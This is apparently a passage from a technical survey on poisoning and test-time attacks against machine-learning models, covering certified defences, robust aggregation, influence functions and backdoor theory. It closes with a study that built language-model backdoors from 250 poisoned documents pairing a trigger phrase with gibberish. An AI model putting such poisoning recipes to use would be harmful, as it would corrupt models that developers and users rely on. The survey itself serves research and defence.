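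The defence recovers more accuracy than the theorem guarantees. Even on clean CIFAR-10 data, adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of the test images under attack. A bound based on their robust risk would therefore allow an ordinary error of about 50%, but the measured error was around 15%.

To protect a model, adversarial training must allow the same kinds of changes that the attack makes. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a data set in which each image consists of a handwritten digit above a small photograph, and either half is enough to predict the label. Networks trained normally use only the digit, so their accuracy falls to about 49% when the test digits are random. Adversarial training that allowed every pixel to change by 0.3 barely helped (51.6% for one network). When it allowed the digit to change completely and kept the photograph fixed, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

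### When the usual radius is too small

Someone who chose adversarial training to withstand test-time perturbations needs to recover robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who tries to lower robust accuracy. The attacker moves each training input towards its correct label, which makes the weak features look stronger than they are.

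In the 401-coordinate example, shifting every coordinate by 0.3 in this direction raises the means to 2.3 and 0.4. The best linear classifier at a given radius weights each coordinate by its mean minus the radius, or by zero if the mean is smaller than the radius. At a radius of 0.3, the weights are 2 and 0.1, the same as those of the vulnerable classifier w = μ from clean data.

| Radius used in training | Weight of the strong coordinate | Weight of each weak coordinate | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at r = 0.3 |
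|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.35 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 99.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0 | 97.7% | 95.5% |

This is consistent with the 2021 theorem, which bounds only the ordinary risk, because ordinary accuracy is excellent in every row. Tao and colleagues prove the general version of the pattern in the table. In their Gaussian model, the training radius must be at least the attacker's radius plus the mean of a weak feature, which here is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

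For any distribution, adversarial training at twice the attacker's radius is enough to bound the robust risk on clean data. The training-time attacker moves a clean input x to a point x̂ at most r away, and a test-time adversary can also move x by up to r. By the triangle inequality, the ball of radius 2r around x̂ contains every point the test-time adversary can reach. The robust risk at r on clean data is therefore at most the robust risk at 2r on the perturbed data.

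The experiments perturbed every training image by up to 8/255, used the usual adversarial training radius of 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Data set | Robust accuracy, clean training data | Robust accuracy, perturbed training data | Ordinary accuracy, clean training data | Ordinary accuracy, perturbed training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 35.4% | 82.2% | 88.1% |
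| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.5% | 35.4% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 18.7% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 18.5% | 12.5% | 49.3% | 55.9% |

The rise in ordinary accuracy makes the attack hard to notice. A developer who checks only unaltered test images would think the new data had improved the model.

Training at 14/255 instead raised robust accuracy on the perturbed CIFAR-10 data to 48.6%, slightly more than the usual radius achieved on clean data. Ordinary accuracy was 80.0%. The best radius was 1.75 times the attacker's, within the proven limit of 2. Finding it takes several compute-intensive training runs, and a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's radius. The attacker also needs to control most of the data. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 50.6%, the same as with entirely clean data.

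### Smaller certified radii

Bounded poisoning can also weaken robustness certificates. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) altered the training images of one class, such as ships in CIFAR-10, by at most 0.03 per colour value and kept the labels. They chose the changes to reduce the average radius that randomized smoothing could later certify for clean test images of that class, counting a wrong prediction as a radius of zero.

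They first found that poisons designed for ordinary training do little damage to models trained for certification. One such poison reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but the accuracy of a network trained on noisy images only fell from 88.8% to 88.4%. Poisons designed for the robust training method did far more damage. The table gives the results for ships with a noise level σ of 0.25. MACER is a method that maximizes the certified radius directly, and SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier.

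| Training method | Average certified radius, clean data | Average certified radius, poisoned data | Correct with a radius above zero, clean data | Correct with a radius above zero, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Across all the methods, noise levels and data sets in their main results, the average radius fell by between 25% and 89%. (The abstract says "more than 30%", but several of the reductions on MNIST were smaller.)

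Mehra and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier fitted by least squares to one-dimensional data. Suppose two equally large classes are centred at −1 and +1, so the boundary is at 0. If the attacker moves all the training points of the left class 0.4 further left, the boundary moves to −0.2. Clean test points of that class are then 0.2 closer to the boundary, so their certified radii shrink by 0.2.

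Even SmoothAdv, which uses adversarial training, lost almost half of its average certified radius. The size of the poison probably matters. Changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.03 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.66, about three times the average certified radius. The triangle-inequality argument would require training at a Euclidean radius larger than 1.66 to guarantee any robustness on clean data.

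### Newer poisons and certificates for training

Much recent work on these attacks comes from people who want to protect data. They add small perturbations to images before publishing them, so that anyone who trains on these "unlearnable examples" without permission gets a poor model. Adversarial training is the obvious way around this protection, so newer protection methods are designed to withstand it.

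*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that two earlier methods designed for this purpose, REM and SEM, work only if the training radius is less than half the radius of the perturbations. This agrees with the 2021 experiments, in which Tao and colleagues often got the best accuracy with a training radius smaller than the attacker's. The 2026 paper's own method does better, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to 45.55% at one of the adversarial training radii it tests. This is compatible with the theorem because the upper bound on CIFAR-10 is loose enough to allow an error that large.

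*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its perturbed images, 21.5 points below training on the originals, and describes the resulting model as largely unusable. But the comparison seems to be with ordinary training on clean data, so part of the gap may come from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy, rather than from the perturbations.

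As with test-time attacks, a better poison could lower any of these accuracies. Two recent papers instead compute guarantees for the training procedure itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how much any allowed poisoning can change the result of a given model and training algorithm, so it can be used to check proposed defences. The bound is valid but can overestimate the effect of poisoning. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this overestimate for standard, unmodified training procedures by solving the worst-case problem exactly, but the computation required probably limits it to small models.

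## Which methods carry over from one problem to the other?

Several methods work for both problems, even though neither guarantee implies the other. Certificates for test inputs carry over to training data if one treats the whole training set as the input. Robust averages carry over to test inputs if the model combines many values and the adversary controls only a minority of them. A method can become much weaker if it depends on a distance that doesn't suit the new problem.

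### The training set as an input

A trained classifier is a function of one input x. Training followed by prediction is a function of two inputs, the training set D and x:

F(D, x) = the label that a model trained on D gives to x.

A test-time perturbation changes the input x, and contamination changes the training set D. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* argues on this basis that randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues applied to x, also works for D. The distance has to change, though, because contamination can replace a training point with anything. The natural distance between two training sets is therefore the number of points, or labels, on which they differ.

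A certificate for F guarantees that no training set within m changes of D would lead to a different label for x. This also covers an attack that has already happened. If an attacker produced D by making at most m changes to clean data, a model trained on the clean data would have given x the same label, though that label can still be wrong.

Guarantees for filtering and other robust estimators bound the estimate's distance from the truth, but only under assumptions about the clean data, such as stability. A certificate for F needs no such assumptions and applies to a single prediction. According to the label-flipping paper, a guarantee for a single prediction is more useful for decisions about individuals, such as loans or parole, where a guarantee of average accuracy doesn't show who might get a wrong decision.

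### Smoothing over training labels

The paper applies the idea to an attacker who can change only labels. With two classes, the smoothed procedure works as follows:

1. Flip each training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the noisy labels and use it to label x.
3. Return the label that is most probable over all the random flips.

If that label has probability p, no attacker can change it by flipping m training labels, as long as

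m ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q)).

The proof compares the noisy labels with and without the attack. Each label that the attacker flips adds (1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q) to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. The most probable label can't change while the divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). (The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one of the f-divergences, the family that gives *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) its name.)

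With p = 0.99, the formula certifies 19 flips when q = 0.4 but none when q = 0.1. To certify 32 flips at q = 0.1, p would have to be about 1 − 10⁻⁵⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could establish such a probability, especially since each sample would require training another classifier.

The paper avoids sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares to fixed image features. Its score for x is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ αᵢyᵢ, with weights that depend on the images but not on the labels. The training labels therefore play the role that pixels play in an ordinary linear classifier. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables then gives a lower bound on p without any random draws, so the certificate holds with certainty. (An exact count in place of the formula certifies about twice as many flips for the same p but takes more computation.)

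In one experiment with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could flip up to 23 training labels, choosing them separately for each test photograph. This attack could make an undefended classifier fail on more than 99% of the test photographs, while the smoothed classifier was certified to classify 81.3% of them correctly. On CIFAR-10, smoothing gave correct predictions, certified against 175 flips among 50,000 labels, for half of the test images. These results assume that the attacker has not influenced the features, which the researchers learned from other data or without labels.

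Smoothing's guarantees weaken much more when the attacker can also change images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) discusses work by Weber and colleagues, who added Gaussian noise to the training images and applied Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The resulting guarantee holds only if the total change to the training set, measured by Euclidean length, is small enough. On 13,007 images of two handwritten digits, the largest certificate covered a change of 2 pixels. An attacker who replaces one image can change all 784 of its pixels, so the certificate doesn't cover even one arbitrary replacement.

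### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi avoid this problem with a method that never measures how far a training point has moved:

1. Assign each training point to one of k groups, using a rule that depends only on the point itself.
2. Train one model on each group.
3. Let the k models vote on the label of x.

Inserting or deleting a training point changes one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "stop sign" and 15 vote "speed limit". Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After nine changes, "stop sign" still wins by at least 26 to 24. After ten, the vote could be tied at 25 to 25, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties.

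Replacing a point counts as two changes, because the old and new points may be in different groups. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers four replacements. Training must also be reproducible, since retraining a model on the same group could otherwise change its vote without any attack. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sort each group before training and fix the random seeds.

With two classes, a majority vote is the median of the votes, and it tolerates corruption of just under half of them. It tolerates corruption of a much smaller share of the training data, because one bad point can corrupt a whole model. To withstand an attacker who replaces 1,000 of the 100,000 road-sign photographs, the vote would need more than 4,000 models. Each would learn from fewer than 25 photographs, and nearly all the models would have to agree.

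The table gives Levine and Feizi's main results. The last column shows the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified.

| Data set | What the attacker may change | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insert or delete any points | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
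| MNIST | Insert or delete any points | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete any points | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete any points | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | Insert or delete any points | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| German traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

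Using more models doesn't always help. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the models were so inaccurate that their votes split, and the certificates got smaller. Nine changes is also very few in a set of 50,000 images, and the vote's 70% accuracy is far below the 95% of ordinary training. The limit assumes that the attacker can choose a different nine changes for each test image, so a single set of nine changes might do less harm.

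The results for label changes are much better because every model can learn features from all the unlabelled images, which the method assumes are unaltered. On CIFAR-10, the figure is 392 flips, compared with 175 for label smoothing. On a version of MNIST with only 1s and 7s, a special form of the method certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels. This is probably because the unlabelled images fall into two clear clusters, so labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit.

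*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by splitting the data into smaller parts and using each part to train several models. Another variant, bagging, trains each model on a random subset, and its guarantees hold only with high probability, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

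Better voting schemes may bring little improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate in a training set of N is at most on the order of N/n. Partition-and-vote reaches that limit, up to a constant factor, if its models learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is true, large improvements must come from models that need less data, which is consistent with the gain from pretrained features.

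The method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* does not require voting, and the paper claims it is the first general method to certify standard training exactly.

### Robust averages inside a network

In the other direction, robust statistics can protect a trained model that averages over many inputs. One example is a graph neural network, which labels the nodes of a network, such as research papers linked by citations. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every node by combining its neighbours' lists, usually with a sum or a mean.

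An attacker can add false links to a node after training. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) observe in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* that each false link adds one data point to the average over that node's neighbours. The neighbourhood is therefore a contaminated sample, even though the attack happens at test time, and a single point can move its mean anywhere.

Geisler and colleagues replace the mean with a "soft medoid". The medoid is the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. The soft version is a weighted average in which point xᵢ has a weight proportional to

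exp(−(1/T) · Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

A small T gives the medoid and a very large T gives the mean. For any finite T, the breakdown point is about 1/2. Suppose T = 10 and a node has seven genuine neighbours with the value 0 and three false ones with the value v. The total distance to the other neighbours is 3v for a genuine neighbour and 7v for a false one, so each false neighbour's weight is e^(−0.4v) times that of a genuine one.

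| Value v of the false neighbours | Mean | Soft medoid, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.00 |

The attacker does best by placing the false values at a moderate distance, and even then the soft medoid moves by only about 0.34.

A bounded shift can still change a label, so Geisler and colleagues also certified predictions with a version of randomized smoothing that adds and removes links at random. The table shows results for Cora ML, a citation network. The last two columns give the average number of links an attacker can add or delete without changing a correct prediction.

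| Aggregation | Accuracy | Certified additions | Certified deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean (standard network) | 82.3% | 0.25 | 5.37 |
| Medoid | 72.4% | 0.73 | 6.28 |
| Soft medoid, T = 1 | 82.3% | 0.66 | 5.70 |
| Soft medoid, T = 0.2 | 77.0% | 0.89 | 6.31 |

The soft medoid more than triples the certified additions, but the average is still below one false link. A breakdown point of 1/2 doesn't help much when a node has two genuine neighbours, since an attacker needs only a few links to outnumber them. All the medoid versions in the table therefore also use graph diffusion, which connects nodes to more distant ones and so gives each average more inputs. Diffusion without the medoid brought little improvement.

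Geisler and colleagues also tried the high-dimensional filter, but it removed few of the false links. They suspect that a node has too few neighbours for the filter to work. This seems likely, because the filter requires a sample size of d/ε², which is 6,400 for their 64-dimensional hidden layers and ε = 0.1.

The new network was less robust than the standard one when the attacker changed the nodes' attributes instead of their links. This may be partly because the median is vulnerable to small changes to many points, and an attack on attributes can make such changes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proposes a related average, the soft median, which has the same breakdown point.

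### Median smoothing

One can create a sample from a single photograph by adding noise to it many times. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture. The corners of a box are numbers, so a vote over classes can't combine the detector's outputs on the noisy copies. A few extreme outputs can distort their mean, which is the obvious substitute.

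Chiang and colleagues take the median instead. They prove that if an adversary moves the picture by a Euclidean distance of at most r, the new median lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the old outputs, where σ is the noise level. In their experiments, r was 0.36 and σ was 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

Suppose the left edge of a box is at pixel 200 in a picture 640 pixels wide, and its position under noise is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The median can move by at most 1.44 × 5 = 7.2 pixels. The corresponding bound for the mean uses only the average output and the range from 0 to 640, so it allows the edge to be anywhere between pixels 17 and 531.

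Adding Gaussian noise to the input makes the median, a tool for contaminated data, useful against perturbed inputs. Without noise, two slightly different pictures are at total variation 1, the maximum. With noise, the total variation between their noisy copies is only 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, where r is the Euclidean distance between the pictures and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For r = σ/2 this is 0.20, as if an adversary had replaced a fifth of the copies. Under that much contamination, the median stays between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the original outputs, and Chiang and colleagues' theorem gives the 31st and 69th. At r/σ = 1.44 the total variation is 0.53, which is more contamination than a median can tolerate, so a general argument about contamination gives no bound. The theorem still gives one because it uses the exact shape of the noise.

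In practice the guarantee is weak. On 5,000 test pictures, the standard detector YOLOv3 had an average precision (a combined measure of missed objects and false detections) of 48.7%. The smoothed detector reached 32.0%, with a certified value of 4.2%. Smoothing also takes 2,000 runs of the detector per picture. Under an attack, the share of objects the smoothed detector found fell by only 1.1%, so its true robustness may be much better than the certificate, although a stronger attack might do more damage.

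### Removing outliers from test data

A batch of test inputs is also a sample, so one can remove outliers from it before classifying the rest. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* does this in the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, where the learner may abstain. If the test distribution is at total variation distance TV from the clean one, the algorithm treats a fraction TV of the batch as outliers and the rest as clean points.

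The procedure resembles filtering, but it looks for polynomials as well as directions. It searches for a polynomial of limited degree whose average square is far larger on the test batch than on clean training inputs. It then removes the test points where the polynomial's square exceeds a threshold, and repeats until it finds no such polynomial. The learner abstains on the removed points.

For example, suppose clean inputs come from N(0, 1) and 60% of the inputs in a test batch equal 100. The average of x² is about 6,000 on the batch and 1 on the training inputs. Hardly any clean input lies more than 50 from zero, so the algorithm can discard everything beyond that. Ordinary robust estimation would fail because most of the batch is outliers, but this method works because the learner can compare the batch with a clean training sample.

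The user sets a number α between 0 and 1. The learner then abstains on at most about α · TV of clean inputs, and on the test points it keeps, the average square of every allowed polynomial is at most 200/α times its clean value. This second property controls the errors because the classifier comes from a polynomial that fits the training labels closely, and the polynomial's squared error on the remaining test points is at most a bounded multiple of its squared error in training.

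The theory requires clean inputs from a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one, and a rule that low-degree polynomials can approximate. The running time is polynomial in the number of coordinates d for a fixed target error γ, but the exponent can be very large. For linear classifiers with some unavoidable error, the exponent is of order 1/γ⁴, ignoring logarithms. When γ is 0.1, 1/γ⁴ is 10,000, which makes the method infeasible for photographs.

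### Influence functions in deep networks

The influence function has carried over as a tool for diagnosis, but it provides no guarantee. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to estimate how a network's prediction would change without a given training point. If θ is the vector of trained parameters and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, removing the training point z changes the loss on a test point z′ by about

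(1/n) · ∇ℓ(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. This requires no retraining. Koh and Liang used such estimates to find errors in data sets, and also to design training-set attacks that people can't see. The same tool therefore serves both defenders and attackers.

An influence function gives a straight-line approximation of the effect of removing points, so its estimates get worse as more points are removed. For example, five zeros and five tens have a mean of 5. If one ten is removed, the estimated mean is 4.5 and the true mean is 4.44. If all five tens are removed, the estimate is 2.5, but the true mean is 0. This error matters for poisoning because the bad points usually come in groups. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order correction, which improved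 the estimates for linear models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) instead adds up more accurate estimates of the effect of removing each point separately.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where the curvature is positive in every direction, which is rarely true of deep networks. *IMU* (2025) summarizes an earlier study in which the formula's estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and their accuracy depended on the network's depth, width and regularization.

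Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on small language models. To check that a model had learned a grammatical construction or a fact from the sentences containing it, they trained a second model with all those sentences removed. They then tested whether influence functions would pick out the removed sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. The paper also cites a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

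A bound on the influence of each training point would limit the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, as it does for the median. Estimates of this influence are too unreliable to provide such a bound for a deep network, and an attacker could exploit their errors.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees each person in a data set that the published result would be almost as likely without their data. A randomized algorithm satisfies it with parameter κ (most papers write ε) if changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of results by at most e^κ. Changing m records therefore multiplies that probability by at most e^(κm).

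Private training also gives a guarantee against contamination. Suppose a private training procedure with κ = 0.1 produces a model that labels a picture "stop sign" with probability 0.9, and the only other label has probability 0.1. After m changes to the training data, the other label's probability is at most 0.1 × e^(0.1m). This stays below 1/2 for up to 16 changes, so "stop sign" remains the more probable answer.

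Label smoothing is a special case, because flipping each label with probability q is the same as randomized response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to let people answer embarrassing questions safely. This flipping keeps the labels private with κ = log((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the privacy argument certifies 9 flips, and the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence certifies 19.

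Differential privacy can also be applied to test inputs. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* credits the original form of randomized smoothing to Lecuyer and colleagues, who adapted it from differential privacy in 2018. The picture takes the place of the data set, and the noise ensures that changing the picture by at most r hardly changes the probability of each label.

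The same mathematics gives both guarantees, but the noise must be added during training to protect against contaminated data and to the input image to protect against perturbations. *Abstract Gradient Training* treats poisoning, privacy and the removal of people's data from a trained model in one framework.

Privacy is a weak defence against a fixed contamination fraction, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of changed records. If an attacker replaces 1,000 of the 100,000 road-sign photographs, κ = 0.1 gives a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. To certify an answer that has probability 0.9, κ would have to be about 0.0016, and a procedure that private might need so much noise that it learned very little.

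## What if an attack uses both stages?

An attacker can corrupt training data to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that does no damage until he alters a test input to trigger it. Suppose he adds a small yellow square to 100 photographs of stop signs, labels them "speed limit" and slips them into the 100,000 training photographs. A network can learn to classify ordinary signs correctly and also learn that a yellow square means "speed limit". Its accuracy on clean photographs doesn't change, so the backdoor can go unnoticed until the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign.

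The backdoor can work even when the guarantee for each stage holds. A contamination guarantee often bounds the average loss on clean inputs, which contain no yellow squares. A certificate with a small perturbation radius in the maximum norm does not cover the square either, because the square changes a few pixels by a large amount.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a spammer who adds an invisible mark to spam emails and gets them into a filter's training data as "not spam". The filter then lets through any later email with the mark. The mark, or trigger, can be visible, as long as it leaves the true label unchanged. The paper cites experiments in which altering a single pixel was enough, and others in which every planted example had a correct label, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

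### Two classifiers in one

The earlier example with one strong and 400 weak coordinates needs only one more coordinate to have a backdoor. Let the new coordinate be 0 in all clean data, like a pixel that is always black. The attacker takes 100 inputs with true label −1, sets the new coordinate to 1 and labels them +1. Now consider the classifier

sign(μ·x + 20t),

where x contains the original 401 coordinates and t is the new one. On clean inputs t is 0, so the classifier is 99.8% accurate, exactly as before. On an input of class −1 with the trigger, the score has mean −8 + 20 = 12 and standard deviation 2.83, so the classifier returns +1 more than 99.99% of the time.

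Ordinary training is likely to find such a classifier, because a larger weight on t lowers the loss on the planted points and does not raise it on the clean ones.

Manoj and Blum prove that this works for linear classifiers whenever the clean data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. If the input has enough extra dimensions and the two classes are well separated, the attacker doesn't need to know the subspace, because a randomly chosen direction will probably work as a trigger.

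### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of a class of classifiers to describe which problems are vulnerable. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in the class gives those labels and still agrees with the true labels on clean data with probability 1. In the example, the inputs with t = 1 form one such set.

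They then prove two results for a learner who picks any classifier with the smallest training error:

- If the memorization capacity for the sets that triggers can produce is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists. If it is k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.
- If it is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success.

The definition of success requires some classifier in the class to fit both the clean and the planted examples perfectly. The theorems also assume that the true labelling rule belongs to the class, an assumption the Gaussian example only nearly satisfies. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates both results.

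The capacity is 0 for linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin if the clean data fill a convex region in every direction, because any change to the boundary then changes the labels of inputs that occur in the clean data. But full coverage doesn't always make the capacity 0. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes once, and the class allows up to seven changes. The six spare changes are enough to label three isolated points in any way, so the capacity is at least 3. In general, more flexible models leave more room for backdoors, although the capacity can never exceed the VC dimension.

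The first theorem also says how many planted examples are enough. If the trigger may fail on a share s of inputs and the attack may fail with probability δ, the number is of order

(V + log(1/δ))/s,

where V is the VC dimension. The number of clean examples does not appear. If the learner collects 100 times as much clean data, the contamination fraction falls by a factor of 100 and the same planted examples still work.

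Adversarial examples and backdoors may also be connected more directly. Manoj and Blum cite work showing that in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model, the existence of adversarial examples implies the existence of backdoors aimed at unusual inputs. The same work also found that detecting these backdoors is computationally intractable.

### Finding the planted examples

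Robust statistics offers a defence, since planted examples are outliers. Manoj and Blum describe spectral signatures, a method that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018. It estimates the mean and covariance of each class, finds the directions of high variance and removes the points that lie far out along them. The method is similar to the filter for robust means, but it works better on the network's internal features than on the pixels. Under suitable conditions, it provably separates most of the planted examples from most of the clean ones.

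The planted points are easier to find in the classifier's features than in the raw data, because a model has to amplify a faint trigger to act on it. The 100 planted points give the extra coordinate t a variance of only 0.001, while the other coordinates have a variance of about 1, so a filter that searches the raw data for the largest variance would miss t. The classifier multiplies t by 20, which raises its variance to 0.4.

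Rescaling can help further. Suppose noise gives t a variance of 0.0001 in clean data. The planted points then raise it elevenfold, to about 0.0011. If the statistician divides each coordinate by its clean standard deviation, t has a variance of 11 and stands out. She needs a robust estimate of that standard deviation, though, because dividing by the contaminated one would give t a variance of 1, like every other coordinate.

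A second defence, iterative trimmed loss minimization, repeatedly picks the training examples with the lowest losses and updates the model on those. It relies on planted examples having higher losses than clean ones, which Manoj and Blum report is true in practice. The defence presumably works best early in training, because a model that has learned the backdoor fits the planted examples well.

### Does adversarial training remove a backdoor?

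Adversarial training can defend against a backdoor attack if the perturbations used in training include the trigger. Suppose the training set has a clean stop sign labelled "stop" and a planted one with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit". A classifier that correctly ignores the square must call both of them stop signs, so it can't fit the planted label. Manoj and Blum use this conflict to detect corrupted data. The learner minimizes the worst-case loss over all allowed triggers on the training set. If that loss stays high, she rejects the data as corrupted. If it is low and she has enough data, the classifier is robust to every allowed trigger. In an experiment on MNIST digits, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of planted examples, and classifiers with a low training loss also had a low worst-case loss on test data.

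Adversarial training can leave the backdoor intact if the trigger is too large for the training radius. Suppose a network uses only the strong coordinate but adds 20 to its score whenever t is above 0.5. At a radius of 0.3 in the maximum norm, the adversary can raise t to 0.3 on a clean input or lower it to 0.7 on a triggered one, and neither change crosses the threshold. The network's robust accuracy on clean inputs is 95.5%, the best a linear classifier can achieve, and the trigger still works nearly every time. Once the radius reaches 0.5, the ranges of t for clean and triggered inputs meet, and no threshold can separate them. Training then favours ignoring t, because the clean examples far outnumber the planted ones.

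Experiments can therefore find that adversarial training helps against backdoors or that it doesn't, depending on whether the trigger is larger than twice the training radius. Adversarial training might even make a model more vulnerable to backdoors, because it makes the model rely on conspicuous features rather than faint ones, and a trigger can be very conspicuous. Manoj and Blum leave open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep networks.

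They also prove that two problems are nearly equivalent:

- Backdoor filtering: remove enough planted examples that adversarial training on the rest gives a classifier robust to all allowed triggers.
- Robust generalization: return such a classifier by any method.

Filtering followed by adversarial training solves the second problem directly. For the other direction, intuitively, a robust classifier gives a planted stop sign its true label, and the mismatch with the label in the training set reveals that the example was planted. The proofs allow planted examples to make up at most a third of the data in one direction and a sixth in the other. A filter for a fraction ε requires a learning method that tolerates 2ε.

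This equivalence connects removing outliers with resisting altered inputs, two otherwise separate problems, but it requires strong assumptions. The learner must know the set of possible triggers, the triggers must not change true labels, and the worst-case loss must have a finite VC dimension. For the equivalence to hold for fast algorithms, the learner must also be able to minimize that loss efficiently. This is possible for linear classifiers with suitable perturbation sets, but nobody knows how to guarantee it for deep networks.

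### 250 documents

Attackers have an obvious opportunity to poison large language models, because developers train them on text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examines how many documents an attacker needs. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%.

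The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient amount for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

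Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, an average of 1,680 each. The table shows how small a share of the training data this was.

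| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the text, he would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of this length to attack the largest model. The experiment shows that the number of documents needed did not grow in proportion to the data, since the largest model would then have required more than 20 times as many as the smallest. It is weaker evidence against slow growth, because the number needed is between 100 and 250 at each size and could have risen within that range.

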